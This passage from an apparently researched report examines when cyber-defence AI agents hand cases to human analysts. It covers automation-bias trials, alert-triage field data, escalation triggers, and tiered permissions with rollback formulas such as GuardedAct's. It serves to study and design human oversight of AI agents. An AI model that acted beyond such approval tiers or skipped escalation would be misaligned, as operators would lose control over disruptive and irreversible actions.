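Bono takes the missed attacks as a reason to let the agent close what it judges harmless, since checking adds little if analysts mostly agree with its verdicts. The review times partly support this. Reviewing the 20 emails that the agent called harmless took about 37 minutes, and 54% of analysts found the planted attack, which works out to over an hour of work per attack found. Among the five emails called malicious, analysts found an attack about every four minutes.

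Attaching a verdict to a case also seems to weaken analysts' check on it. Without the verdict, 83% of analysts caught the attack. If such emails are closed automatically, nobody will catch it. Hiding the verdict might restore the check, but it would also lead to more false alarms. At the control group's error rate, analysts would raise almost seven among the 19 harmless emails in that pile, compared with fewer than three when they saw the verdicts.

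The analysts' reliance on the agent was also fairly reasonable given how the trial scored them. Someone who agreed with all 20 "harmless" verdicts without reading the emails would have earned 19 points and saved time. On average, the Aware group earned about 18.5 points on 20 such emails and the control group about 15.7. An operations centre that loses far more from a missed attack than from a false alarm would want analysts to behave differently, and might have to change how it rewards them.

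The order of the queue may explain part of the difference. In the Aware group, the planted miss always came after the first five emails, when analysts may have been tired or stopped expecting attacks. In the control group it could come anywhere. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts, so its results could show whether the verdict or the order caused the extra errors. If it missed about 17% of these emails, the verdict did, and if it missed closer to 46%, the order did. The paper's comparison of errors leaves this group out. A further trial could give analysts the agent's "harmless" emails with the verdict, without it, or with the verdict revealed only after they answer.

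The cause of the higher miss rate matters for the cost rule. In the earlier example of 104 handovers a day, letting the agent settle everything cost 450, and handing over with no holding action cost 284 at h = 0.1. Handing over costs about 316 at the control group's miss rate of 17%, and about 446 at a miss rate of 46%, which removes nearly all of the benefit even if analysts clear every harmless case. If seeing the agent's verdict caused the extra misses, the agent should probably withhold its guess when it hands over a case it is unsure about.

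Phishing is among the most familiar attacks, so the trial doesn't show how analysts handle new ones. The planted misses were also emails the agent had in fact judged correctly. Emails that really fool the agent may be harder for people to judge too, in which case both miss rates are too low.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) describes a trial of an agent from a second vendor, Dropzone AI. In it, 148 security staff investigated two familiar kinds of alert, unauthorised access to cloud storage and a series of failed logins, either manually or with the agent. On the first alert, those with the agent were 45% faster, and their accuracy was 97% against 86% for those working manually. On the second, they were 61% faster, and their accuracy was 85% against 81%. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst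 Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025), gives the gain in accuracy as 22% to 29%, which doesn't match those scores. Dropzone supported the project but did not influence its findings, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Both groups reported similar confidence in their answers, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the analysts did not over-rely on the AI. This is weak evidence, since someone who accepts a wrong answer can be as confident as someone who has checked a right one. Planted errors would have tested for over-reliance directly, but none of the accounts mentions any.

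### Automation bias and confidence displays

Automation bias is researchers' term for relying too much on a machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The extra mistakes in Microsoft's trial were errors of omission. In cyber-defence, this kind of error means that the analyst also misses an attack the agent overlooked.

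The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

The evidence on experts is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer, while studies of experts doing something close to their real job found weak effects or none. Microsoft's trial goes against that pattern, because its participants were professionals doing a task from their own field with money at stake.

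People rely less on the machine if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, warn that such methods can lead experienced analysts to ignore useful advice. Their own assistant suggests which information to look at and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, but never recommends an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with the assistant and took 24% less time. The other tests used trained programs in place of analysts.

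Many tools show analysts a confidence score instead. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% when they saw a short written reason, 78% when they saw what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% when they saw a confidence bar with a reason available on request. Each person judged only four alerts per display, and Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the design advice preliminary. The paper gives no separate results for alerts on which the AI was wrong, so it is unclear whether the better displays helped people spot its errors or just persuaded them to follow advice that was usually right. Some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically.

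In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) report that their proposed confidence display cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 for one classifier, but they simulated the analysts with fixed rules. The baseline rule escalates an alert when the classifier's probability of an attack is at least 0.5. With the proposed display, the rule escalates when the probability is at least about 0.09 or is close to one half. Lowering the threshold would have much the same effect without a display. They plan an experiment with 40 people but have not yet run it.

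Showing people an AI's confidence probably helps only when that confidence is accurate. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites an experiment by Nguyen and others in which a confidence display helped when the AI was well calibrated and did harm when it was not. Herzog and colleagues found that most malware classifiers' confidence became a poorer guide to their errors as the files changed. An analyst who trusts the score may therefore make mistakes most often on unfamiliar attacks.

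### People and agents defending a network

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, came closest to directly comparing people with learned agents. They built a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees and ran an automated attacker on it for two hours at a time. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. The penalty combined the harm from compromised machines with the disruption from the defender's own actions. The learned agents were trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Five people with experience of log analysis did the same task, two against an attacker that explored widely and three against one that took a direct route.

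| Defender | Exploring attacker: total cost (attack + disruption) | Direct attacker: total cost (attack + disruption) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,875 (1,806 + 1,069) | 2,956 (2,141 + 815) |
| Agent trained with noisy alerts | 8,597 (3,032 + 5,565) | 5,812 (1,655 + 4,157) |
| Agent trained without noise | 14,270 (1,815 + 12,456) | 13,205 (1,435 + 11,770) |
| Fixed rule that acts on alerts | 12,157 (2,050 + 10,107) | 9,525 (1,479 + 8,046) |
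| No defence | 10,875 (10,875 + 0) | 2,883 (2,883 + 0) |

People had by far the lowest total loss among the defenders that acted, mainly because they ignored false alerts. They were not consistently better at limiting the attack itself. Against the direct attacker, both agents allowed less damage than people did, and doing nothing led to about as much loss as the human defence.

The noisy training used a false-alert rate of 1% for each kind of attack step, but the rate was about 3.3% on the real machines, with employees at work. The agents therefore faced unfamiliar conditions partly because of ordinary office activity, like the accounting firm's new backups. Handing these harmless alerts to an expert would have helped. However, the attacks were not chosen to be new, and the study involved only five people and used no language model.

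The game in *Bounded Reasoning*, from October 2026, is much simpler. A cloud system has six weak points, and in each of 40 rounds the defender protects one while an attacker picks one to strike. The attacker was a reinforcement-learning program that chose mostly at random at first and less randomly later. The defenders were 80 online workers from software and IT. All of them saw the payoffs and results, and half also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker.

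The forecasts made no reliable difference. People who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value and the others 85.3%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. In rounds 11 to 20, people in both groups scored lower than two automated defenders, but in the last ten rounds they scored slightly higher on average. Those defenders had only the same 40 rounds to learn and began by choosing mostly at random, so beating them is little evidence that people would beat a fully trained agent. People also tended to avoid a weak point after failing to protect it, choosing it again 8% to 13% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. An observant attacker could exploit this by striking the same place twice.

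In that game each person defended alone. Blakely, Billings and colleagues studied real teams at a NATO exercise in 2022 (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Six teams looked after a network connected to a simulated power grid, and half of them, chosen at random, had a prototype defence agent. With three teams in each group, the study could detect only a very large effect, and part of the evaluation relied on what participants said about themselves.

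Other researchers build partners that imitate human decisions. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), people defended a CAGE network alone, and a model of human learning made similar choices against the same two attackers. Aref and colleagues also cite an experiment by Du and others in which people worked with such cognitive agents. They summarise a review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together did not on average beat the better of the two working alone. This was mainly the case in tasks that involve making a decision.

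### New problems in a hacking contest

The best source for a comparison on problems that nobody has seen before is a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour contest with 17 newly written challenges, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the study, 34 of them undergraduates. They could use an AI assistant running on Claude models. Separately, the researchers gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents, each with three of those models.

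The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost under $100. People did better than the agents only in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so a newer model would probably score higher.

The developers then reran the agent on the five challenges it had failed, giving it occasional hints. It solved two more, which lifted it to first place. On one of them, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to run a program with a graphical window on a machine without a display. A human told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. This handover was useful, but the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed, and the agent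 never detected that it was stuck.

The contestants checked their assistant's work less than they had expected to. Most said beforehand that they preferred to understand AI-written code before running it, but they typically returned the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Tang and colleagues also found that people who knew the subject well got better results from the assistant, because they could tell it what they had noticed and which ideas seemed promising.

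None of these experiments shows people beating current agents on unfamiliar attacks, so there is little direct support for the assumption that an analyst will make better decisions when the agent can't handle an attack. The contest's problems were new, but they were puzzles with no employees to disturb or intruder to stop, and the human teams had AI help. Nyberg and colleagues' five defenders did beat learned agents on a realistic network, but the agents were small and the attacks ordinary.

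A proper test would use attacks created after the agent's model was finished, so they could not have been in its training data, and mix them with harmless changes that look just as odd. Professional analysts and the agent would first judge the same cases separately. Analysts would then receive only the cases the agent handed over, some with its verdict and some without, while the attack continued. Telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one would take roughly 200 independent judgements in each group.

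## Field evidence: alert loads, surveys and incidents

Working security teams can supply some of the figures that the cost rule requires and experiments can't provide, such as how few alerts are real attacks and how long an analyst takes to respond. The evidence consists of interviews, logs, surveys and accounts of single incidents, and its reliability varies widely.

### Interviews with analysts

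The most detailed interviews predate language-model agents. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, five of them in Britain. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 18 thought that detecting attacks still required a human. Only two used tools based on machine learning.

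The paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This figure was the analyst's impression and had not been measured. Other interviewees explained that most such alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it is looking for but the activity has a legitimate reason. One centre's customer sold folding tables, and every sale of a "drop table" raised an alarm because the same words are a database command that attackers use to delete data. At another centre, analysts investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them.

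Benign triggers resemble the accounting firm's new backups. Better detection wouldn't remove them, because the detection is already correct. To recognise them, analysts need to know what the business is doing, and those at outside operations centres often don't. Some analysts at outside centres said they reported almost anything suspicious to the customer because they feared fines or looking incompetent. One said their centre had no authority to cut off a customer's connections. If the accounting firm's centre works the same way, the agent hands the case to an analyst, who has to pass it to the firm's owner, and the thief keeps copying until the owner responds.

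Alahmadi and colleagues reached their participants through senior managers, so the sample wasn't random. They also asked for opinions rather than testing judgement. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested judgement on a small scale in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 employees of a working centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason.

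The 17% error rate is higher than the 10% in the worked examples (h = 0.1), and it applies to alarms from the employees' own workplace. The employees would probably do worse on an unfamiliar attack. If the reasons are missing, an agent that learns from analysts can copy their decisions without learning what justified them.

### Logs from a research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed logs from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security operations centre has nine people. Between December 2020 and July 2022, a single network-monitoring tool there raised 14.4 million alerts, or about 25,000 a day.

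| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Only 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, concerned successful attacks. Nearly all of those apparently came from one break-in in November 2021, which raised 1,101 alerts. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four could not be detected from the network alerts. An agent that read only these alerts would have had nothing to hand to a human expert in those four cases, as with most of the unfamiliar attacks in Canale's simulated company.

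An automatic blocker handled 45% of the alerts, mostly by cutting off the addresses that caused them, which left about 13,800 a day. Examining each of these for 15 minutes would take more than 3,400 hours of work a day, too much for nine people.

These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual machines. But they are counts from logs, and they support Axelsson's argument that harmless events far outnumber successful attacks.

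### A system that closes alerts at Sophos

Few alert-sorting systems have published results from use in a working security operations centre. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found field evidence in only a small subset.

The security company Sophos has published one such record, for a system called AACT. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, by Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), two of them Sophos employees, describes how the system learns from analysts' past decisions. For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated that category of alert over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and for all customers. It also checks how analysts treated other alerts about the same people and machines. A classifier then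 estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise, it passes the alert to an analyst with a priority score.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%, where false negatives are alerts that AACT closed but that deserved investigation. To estimate the rate, they sent analysts a sample from every category of alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed.

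AACT may have wrongly closed about 5,700 of the 3.1 million alerts. This assumes that 1.36% is the share of alerts deserving investigation that AACT closed, and that analysts would have investigated about 13.5% of all alerts, as they did in the team's main dataset. Turcotte and colleagues put the number of wrongly closed alerts at less than one a week for each customer. In all but two cases, the same attack also raised alerts that AACT passed on. The team blames the two missed incidents on analysts who had mislabelled earlier alerts. The count of two can only include incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

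The false-negative rate also measures agreement with analysts, who can be wrong. If analysts regularly dismiss the signs of some attack, AACT will learn to dismiss them too, and the analysts who check the sample may miss the error.

The Sophos data also give a rough idea of how often an unfamiliar kind of alert arrives. The main dataset had 1.2 million alerts in 4,002 categories, but 2,246 of them accounted for 99.8% of the alerts. The other 1,756 categories therefore shared only about 2,400 alerts in six months, or 13 a day across all customers. A centre could hand all of these to an analyst with little extra work. However, some of the rare categories exist only because of inconsistent titles, and an unfamiliar attack can set off a common kind of alert. For example, the use of a stolen password might raise only the usual warning about an unfamiliar sign-in.

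Turcotte and colleagues also ran an older system, DeepCase, on alerts from simulated attacks in test networks. DeepCase gives no verdict when its confidence is low or when an alert is too far from any known group. It left about 7% of the alerts unjudged, and three-quarters of those concerned attacks, so handing them to an analyst would have been worthwhile. But the alerts were much less varied than those at Sophos, where unfamiliar but harmless activity is probably far more common.

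### Surveys by security vendors

In February 2026, Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting attacks, surveyed 1,450 security professionals. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that their organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, describes a survey that Dropzone AI published in November. It found that 55% of alerts are never investigated, that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert, and that 39% of respondents used AI in full production. A third vendor, Darktrace, reports in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 87% of more than 1,500 professionals surveyed said they were seeing more AI-driven threats.

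All three companies sell products for the problem they asked about. Antipov points out that Vectra's figures come from survey answers, not logs. People who feel overwhelmed may also be more willing to fill in a survey about their workload.

Even accurate survey answers would be weak evidence about handovers. AACT closed 61% of its alerts without an analyst, so a high share of uninvestigated alerts could result from neglect or from sensible automation. The cost rule depends on how many of the uninvestigated alerts concerned attacks, which a survey can't measure because respondents don't know which attacks they missed.

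### Familiar attacks at higher speed

On 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools search more thoroughly than people, work faster and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

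Attackers also relied on familiar methods in Yang and colleagues' older records, which cover 227 successful attacks over 20 years. They most commonly got in through an existing user's account, often with stolen credentials.

Handovers become harder to justify if most new attacks are familiar and fast. In the earlier base-rate example, five of 10,000 daily decisions concerned unfamiliar attacks. Suppose that noisy, familiar attacks double the number of decisions while the number of unfamiliar attacks stays the same, and that attackers do twice as much damage while the agent waits for an analyst.

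| Daily loss on the flagged cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent settles them all | 450 | 450 |
| Handover with nothing done meanwhile, 1% wrongly flagged | 284 | 520 |
| Handover with a holding action, 0.045% wrongly flagged | 99 | 140 |

When attacks are faster, handing cases over with the less accurate monitor is worse than letting the agent get every unfamiliar attack wrong. With the more accurate monitor and a holding action, handing cases over still prevents more than two-thirds of the loss. An accurate monitor and a good holding action therefore become more valuable as attacks get faster.

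Attacks that are familiar to defenders can still be new to an agent, and the attacks may also be changing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had planted no flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Attackers with such models could break in by methods no defender has seen, even if they then steal passwords and copy files as before.

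### How long attackers and analysts take

The available times measure different things, and two of them come from the same break-in.

| Interval | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From putting a vulnerable cloud machine online to its exploitation | Under 2 minutes | One observation by Darktrace |
| From break-in to the first scan of other computers | About 2 minutes | One attack in 2021, Yang and colleagues |
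| From alert to an analyst's decision | 1 to 16 minutes for the middle 90% of alerts | Sophos records, Turcotte and colleagues |
| From first alert to a human response at night | 3 hours 27 minutes | The same attack in 2021, Yang and colleagues |
| Investigation after a successful attack | 53 days on average | 28 attacks since 2016, Yang and colleagues |
| Identifying and containing a data breach | 241 days | IBM's 2025 report, cited by Wei and colleagues |

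The Sophos times are close to the 15 minutes assumed in the worked examples. They come from a large company that watches its customers' systems around the clock, and include many alerts that analysts could dismiss at a glance.

The response to the 2021 attack took much longer. At 3:42 a.m., an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the server scanned 250 outside computers and set off the first alert. The automatic blocker stopped the intruder's scans of other machines inside the centre, but the server stayed online and tried to guess passwords over 5,164 connections before an analyst noticed and cut it off at 7:11 a.m.

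By then the server had raised 1,100 alerts, whereas the average computer there raised 0.14 in four hours. A monitor that only counted alerts could have spotted it. If the system had then isolated the server as a holding action, most of the three and a half hours of scanning would not have happened.

The delay fits a wider pattern in the centre's records. More attacks began outside office hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during office hours, particularly between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre is always staffed, but has fewer people at night. The damage done while waiting for an analyst therefore depends on the time of day as well as the kind of attack.

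### The Target breach

In 2013, intruders installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues, drawing on press reports, write that Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye a few months earlier. The tool detected the malware and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

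The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most centres avoid automatic actions too, because frequent false alarms make them fear disrupting the business. They suggest that similar distrust may have led the Minneapolis team to disregard the alarm, but this is an inference about the team's thinking.

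The tool detected the attack and the first team passed the warning on, so better detection of unfamiliar attacks would not have helped. In the cost rule, h, the chance of human error, was 1 in this case. Target had also given up the one automatic response that might have limited the damage. We can't tell from one breach how often analysts ignore a correct warning, because cases in which they act on one rarely become well known.

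### When a defence harms legitimate users

The Illinois logs contain a rare measurement of how often an automatic defence acts on harmless activity. The designers meant the blocker to act only on patterns that strongly suggested an attack, but benign activity, such as scans by outside security companies, triggered 39% of the alerts it handled. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that one of the centre's staff had set up to test the blocker.

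Many of these blocks probably did no harm, since a scanner can lose its connection without interrupting anyone's work. Yang and colleagues don't report how many researchers lost access, for how long, or how much harm it did them. Organisations rarely publish such details, so the field evidence provides no usable figure for the harm caused by a wrongful containment.

Two of the best-known failures of security software came from faulty updates. In April 2010, an update led McAfee's antivirus program to mistake a core Windows XP file for malware and quarantine it, which left many computers restarting repeatedly. In July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand. Only the McAfee failure involved a wrong decision about a file, but both cases show how much damage a single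 error can do when the same software runs on many machines.

Hurried patching can also interrupt legitimate work, because teams that install many updates quickly have less time to test each one. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes an NCSC warning to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws. By November 2026, according to Martin, major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update.

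### Agents that repair a cloud network

Agents with wider powers already work on network faults. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service that deals with failed hardware, software bugs and wrong settings, but not attacks.

One agent decides whether the system can handle that type of incident. A second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the change if it didn't work. The system calls an engineer when its confidence is low, when an incident differs too much from known patterns, when a repair could affect too many devices, or when an agent fails to respond in time.

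Malik reports that when the type of failure is well understood, the system resolves over 90% of incidents without a human, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs affected customers. Unnecessary repairs at this rate can be tolerable if the system limits their reach and can undo them.

The figures are less informative about unfamiliar incidents. The 90% covers only categories that Microsoft had already approved for the system, and Malik, who works there, doesn't say how many incidents that was. He also doesn't report how many cases the system escalated as new, or how often engineers agreed that those cases needed an engineer. Faults are also easier to recognise than intruders in one respect, because intruders try to pass as normal activity.

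## Designs and official guidance: how to hand over without stopping the network

Microsoft's repair system can limit the reach of its mistakes and undo them, but a hospital has less room for error. Suppose a hospital's scheduling server, which holds clinic appointments and the next day's operating lists, starts connecting at 3 a.m. to machines it has never contacted before, using an account that belongs to the hospital's IT supplier. The defence agent saw nothing like this in training. The supplier may be installing a new program, or an intruder may have stolen the account and be spreading through the network.

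The agent needs rules for when to call a human expert, what to do while waiting and what to do if no one answers. Researchers have proposed designs for these steps and governments have published advice, but tests so far have covered only parts of the process. None of the designs below has been used against a live attacker or tested with analysts in a published trial.

### What triggers the handover

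Four things could trigger a handover at the hospital: the connections are unfamiliar, the agent has low confidence in any explanation, the server is critical to the hospital's work, and the strongest response can't be undone. That response, rebuilding the server from a clean copy, would erase the evidence and any bookings made since the last backup.

The agent needs a monitor or a score to detect unfamiliarity or low confidence, and both make the kinds of error that earlier tests found. Staff can list the critical machines and irreversible actions in advance, regardless of what the agent recognises.

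*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) combines several triggers. A counter raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 sign-ins within ten seconds. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses what to investigate next, such as the firewall or the account directory. It can't give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. If its probabilities are spread too evenly across the options, the system must call a human.

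However, another rule in the same design passes on only high-confidence alerts and files the rest in an archive, which analysts may or may not read. An uncertain case seems to fall under both rules, and the paper doesn't state which takes priority, so at the hospital it's unclear whether anyone would get a call at 3 a.m.

In May 2026, the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human when a situation is uncertain, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies note that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge.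 A fixed rule that applies before the model reads the case, as in Canale's simulated company, avoids relying on the model to recognise such questions.

### Which actions the agent may take alone

SENTINEL-RL sorts its agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can always gather information by itself. It can take reversible containment actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second language model has checked the evidence. Irreversible actions need a human's authorisation. For every action it proposes, the agent must also write a rollback script, which contains commands that would reverse the action.

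The paper isn't consistent about these rules. Elsewhere, it requires human approval for any change to the network, even a reversible one. It also counts disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although staff can reconnect it in seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues may have put disconnection in the top tier because it is so disruptive, but a disruptive action can still be reversible. Here is one way to sort the hospital's options by both disruption and reversibility.

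| Action on the scheduling server | Can staff undo it? | Disruption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its logs | Nothing to undo | None | Agent |
| Block its connections to machines it doesn't normally contact | Yes, in seconds | Little | Agent, with a time limit |
| Isolate it completely | Yes, but not the effects of the outage | All scheduling stops | Human, or agent under a standing order for quiet hours |
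| Rebuild it from a clean copy | No, because evidence and new bookings are lost | Scheduling stops for hours | Human |

A rollback script can reverse a change to a setting, but not the harm the change caused while it was in force. If isolating a hospital server delays a patient's surgery, reconnecting the server doesn't give the patient back their slot. Whether an action is reversible therefore also depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime.

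### GuardedAct's rollback confidence

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility and disruption in one formula. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs faults in server software and was not built for attacks. A language model proposes actions of five fixed types, and a simulated copy of the system estimates how much each would disrupt. This estimate, the blast radius, is

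B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a),

where the sum runs over services up to three connections away from the target. w(s) is a service's rate of requests, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period in which action a would seriously slow the service or raise its error rate. The rollback confidence is then

RC(a) = 1 − [B(a) / B_max] × [1 − r(a)],

where r(a) measures how easily staff can undo that type of action and B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. From 30 past recoveries, the team set r at 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration, 0.45 for limiting traffic, 0.30 for redirecting it, 0.20 for draining a machine (moving its work elsewhere) and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out an action if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a human.

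Suppose the hospital's server supports ward lists (w = 0.5), booking screens (0.3) and messages to patients (0.2). Limiting its traffic would disrupt the ward lists for 10% of the simulated period and the other two services for 30%. The blast radius of limiting traffic is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.20. Suppose also that a restart has a blast radius of 0.40, and that draining the server has a blast radius of 1.00 because no spare machine can take over its work.

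| Action | r | B | RC if the model proposes all three | RC if it doesn't propose draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit traffic | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 (act) | 0.73 (act) |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 (act) | 0.10 (ask) |
| Drain | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 (ask) | – |

The restart would do the same damage in both cases, but GuardedAct carries it out without human approval only if the model has also proposed something worse. If the model proposed nothing except limiting traffic, that action would score 0.45 and go to a human. This happens because B_max depends on the list of proposals, so the most disruptive action on the list always scores exactly r. A designer could avoid the problem by fixing B_max in advance, for example at the greatest disruption the hospital would accept overnight.

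Restoring an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, however many services it disrupts. The weights are also a poor fit for a hospital at night, because a service that an emergency team rarely uses but urgently needs would have almost no effect on the score. Unlike the cost rule, the formula has no term for the damage an attack does while the agent waits.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct in 500 trials with five kinds of fault on a public test application. It restored normal service in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64% when the language model acted directly. The share of healthy services harmed by the repair fell from 25.6% to 5.2%. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but it also increased the share of actions sent to a human from 5% to 80% and reduced recoveries from 94% to 65%.

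At the default threshold, GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a human, but recovery took only 61.4 seconds on average. The same model without the simulation or human review took 52.6 seconds, and the simulation added 8.2 seconds. That leaves 0.6 seconds for human review, so the trials probably didn't include the time a real person would take.

### Acting, waiting or holding

Suppose the hospital's on-call analyst decides the case correctly at 4 a.m. An intruder, if there is one, takes over another machine every 15 minutes, and rebuilding the server takes four hours. If the agent closes the case, nobody notices an intruder until the day staff arrive at 8 a.m. All these figures are invented.

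| Response at 3 a.m. | Lost scheduling service if harmless | Lost scheduling service if an attack | Further machines lost in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone: closes the case | 0 hours | 4 hours, during clinics | 20 |
| Agent alone: rebuilds the server | 4 hours | 4 hours | 0 |
| Agent waits for the analyst | 0 hours | 4 hours | 4 |
| Agent isolates the server until the analyst decides | 1 hour | 5 hours | 0 |
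| Agent blocks only unusual connections until the analyst decides | 0 hours | 4 hours | 1 |

The last row assumes that the intruder reaches one machine through a connection the server normally uses. Even then, blocking only the unusual connections saves three machines and loses no more service than waiting does. If the activity is harmless, the block delays the supplier's work by an hour.

Complete isolation is harder to judge. If the chance of an attack is p, isolation loses an average of 1 + 4p hours of service. An immediate rebuild always loses four hours, so it loses less than isolation only if p is above 0.75. An agent that has never seen this behaviour has no grounds for being that confident of an attack. Compared with waiting, isolation loses one more hour whether or not there is an attack, and saves an average of 4p machines. If p is 0.1, isolation is better than waiting only if losing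 a machine does more harm than two and a half hours without scheduling.

Few studies have tested a holding action. The automatic restore in the CAGE 2 experiments was closer to a rebuild. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for schools and colleges that can block an address or limit its traffic for a set time and then remove the rule. Fixed rules choose the response, and a language model only explains it. The prototype can act at once on high-risk alerts if the current policy allows it. It refers medium-risk alerts to an administrator and keeps monitoring the source of low-risk ones. The firewall rules worked as intended in all 12 tests, but the tests used simulated alerts on a single computer and didn't measure wrongful blocks or interrupted services.

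### Where a holding action fails

The hospital may be unable to isolate the suspicious machine. If the emergency department looks up arriving patients through the scheduling server, for example, cutting it off would delay treatment, even at 3 a.m. The agent could instead suspend the supplier's account and have other machines refuse connections from the server. This protects the rest of the network but leaves any intruder on the server. Whether a machine can be isolated also depends on preparation, because a department that has practised registering patients on paper can manage without the server for an hour.

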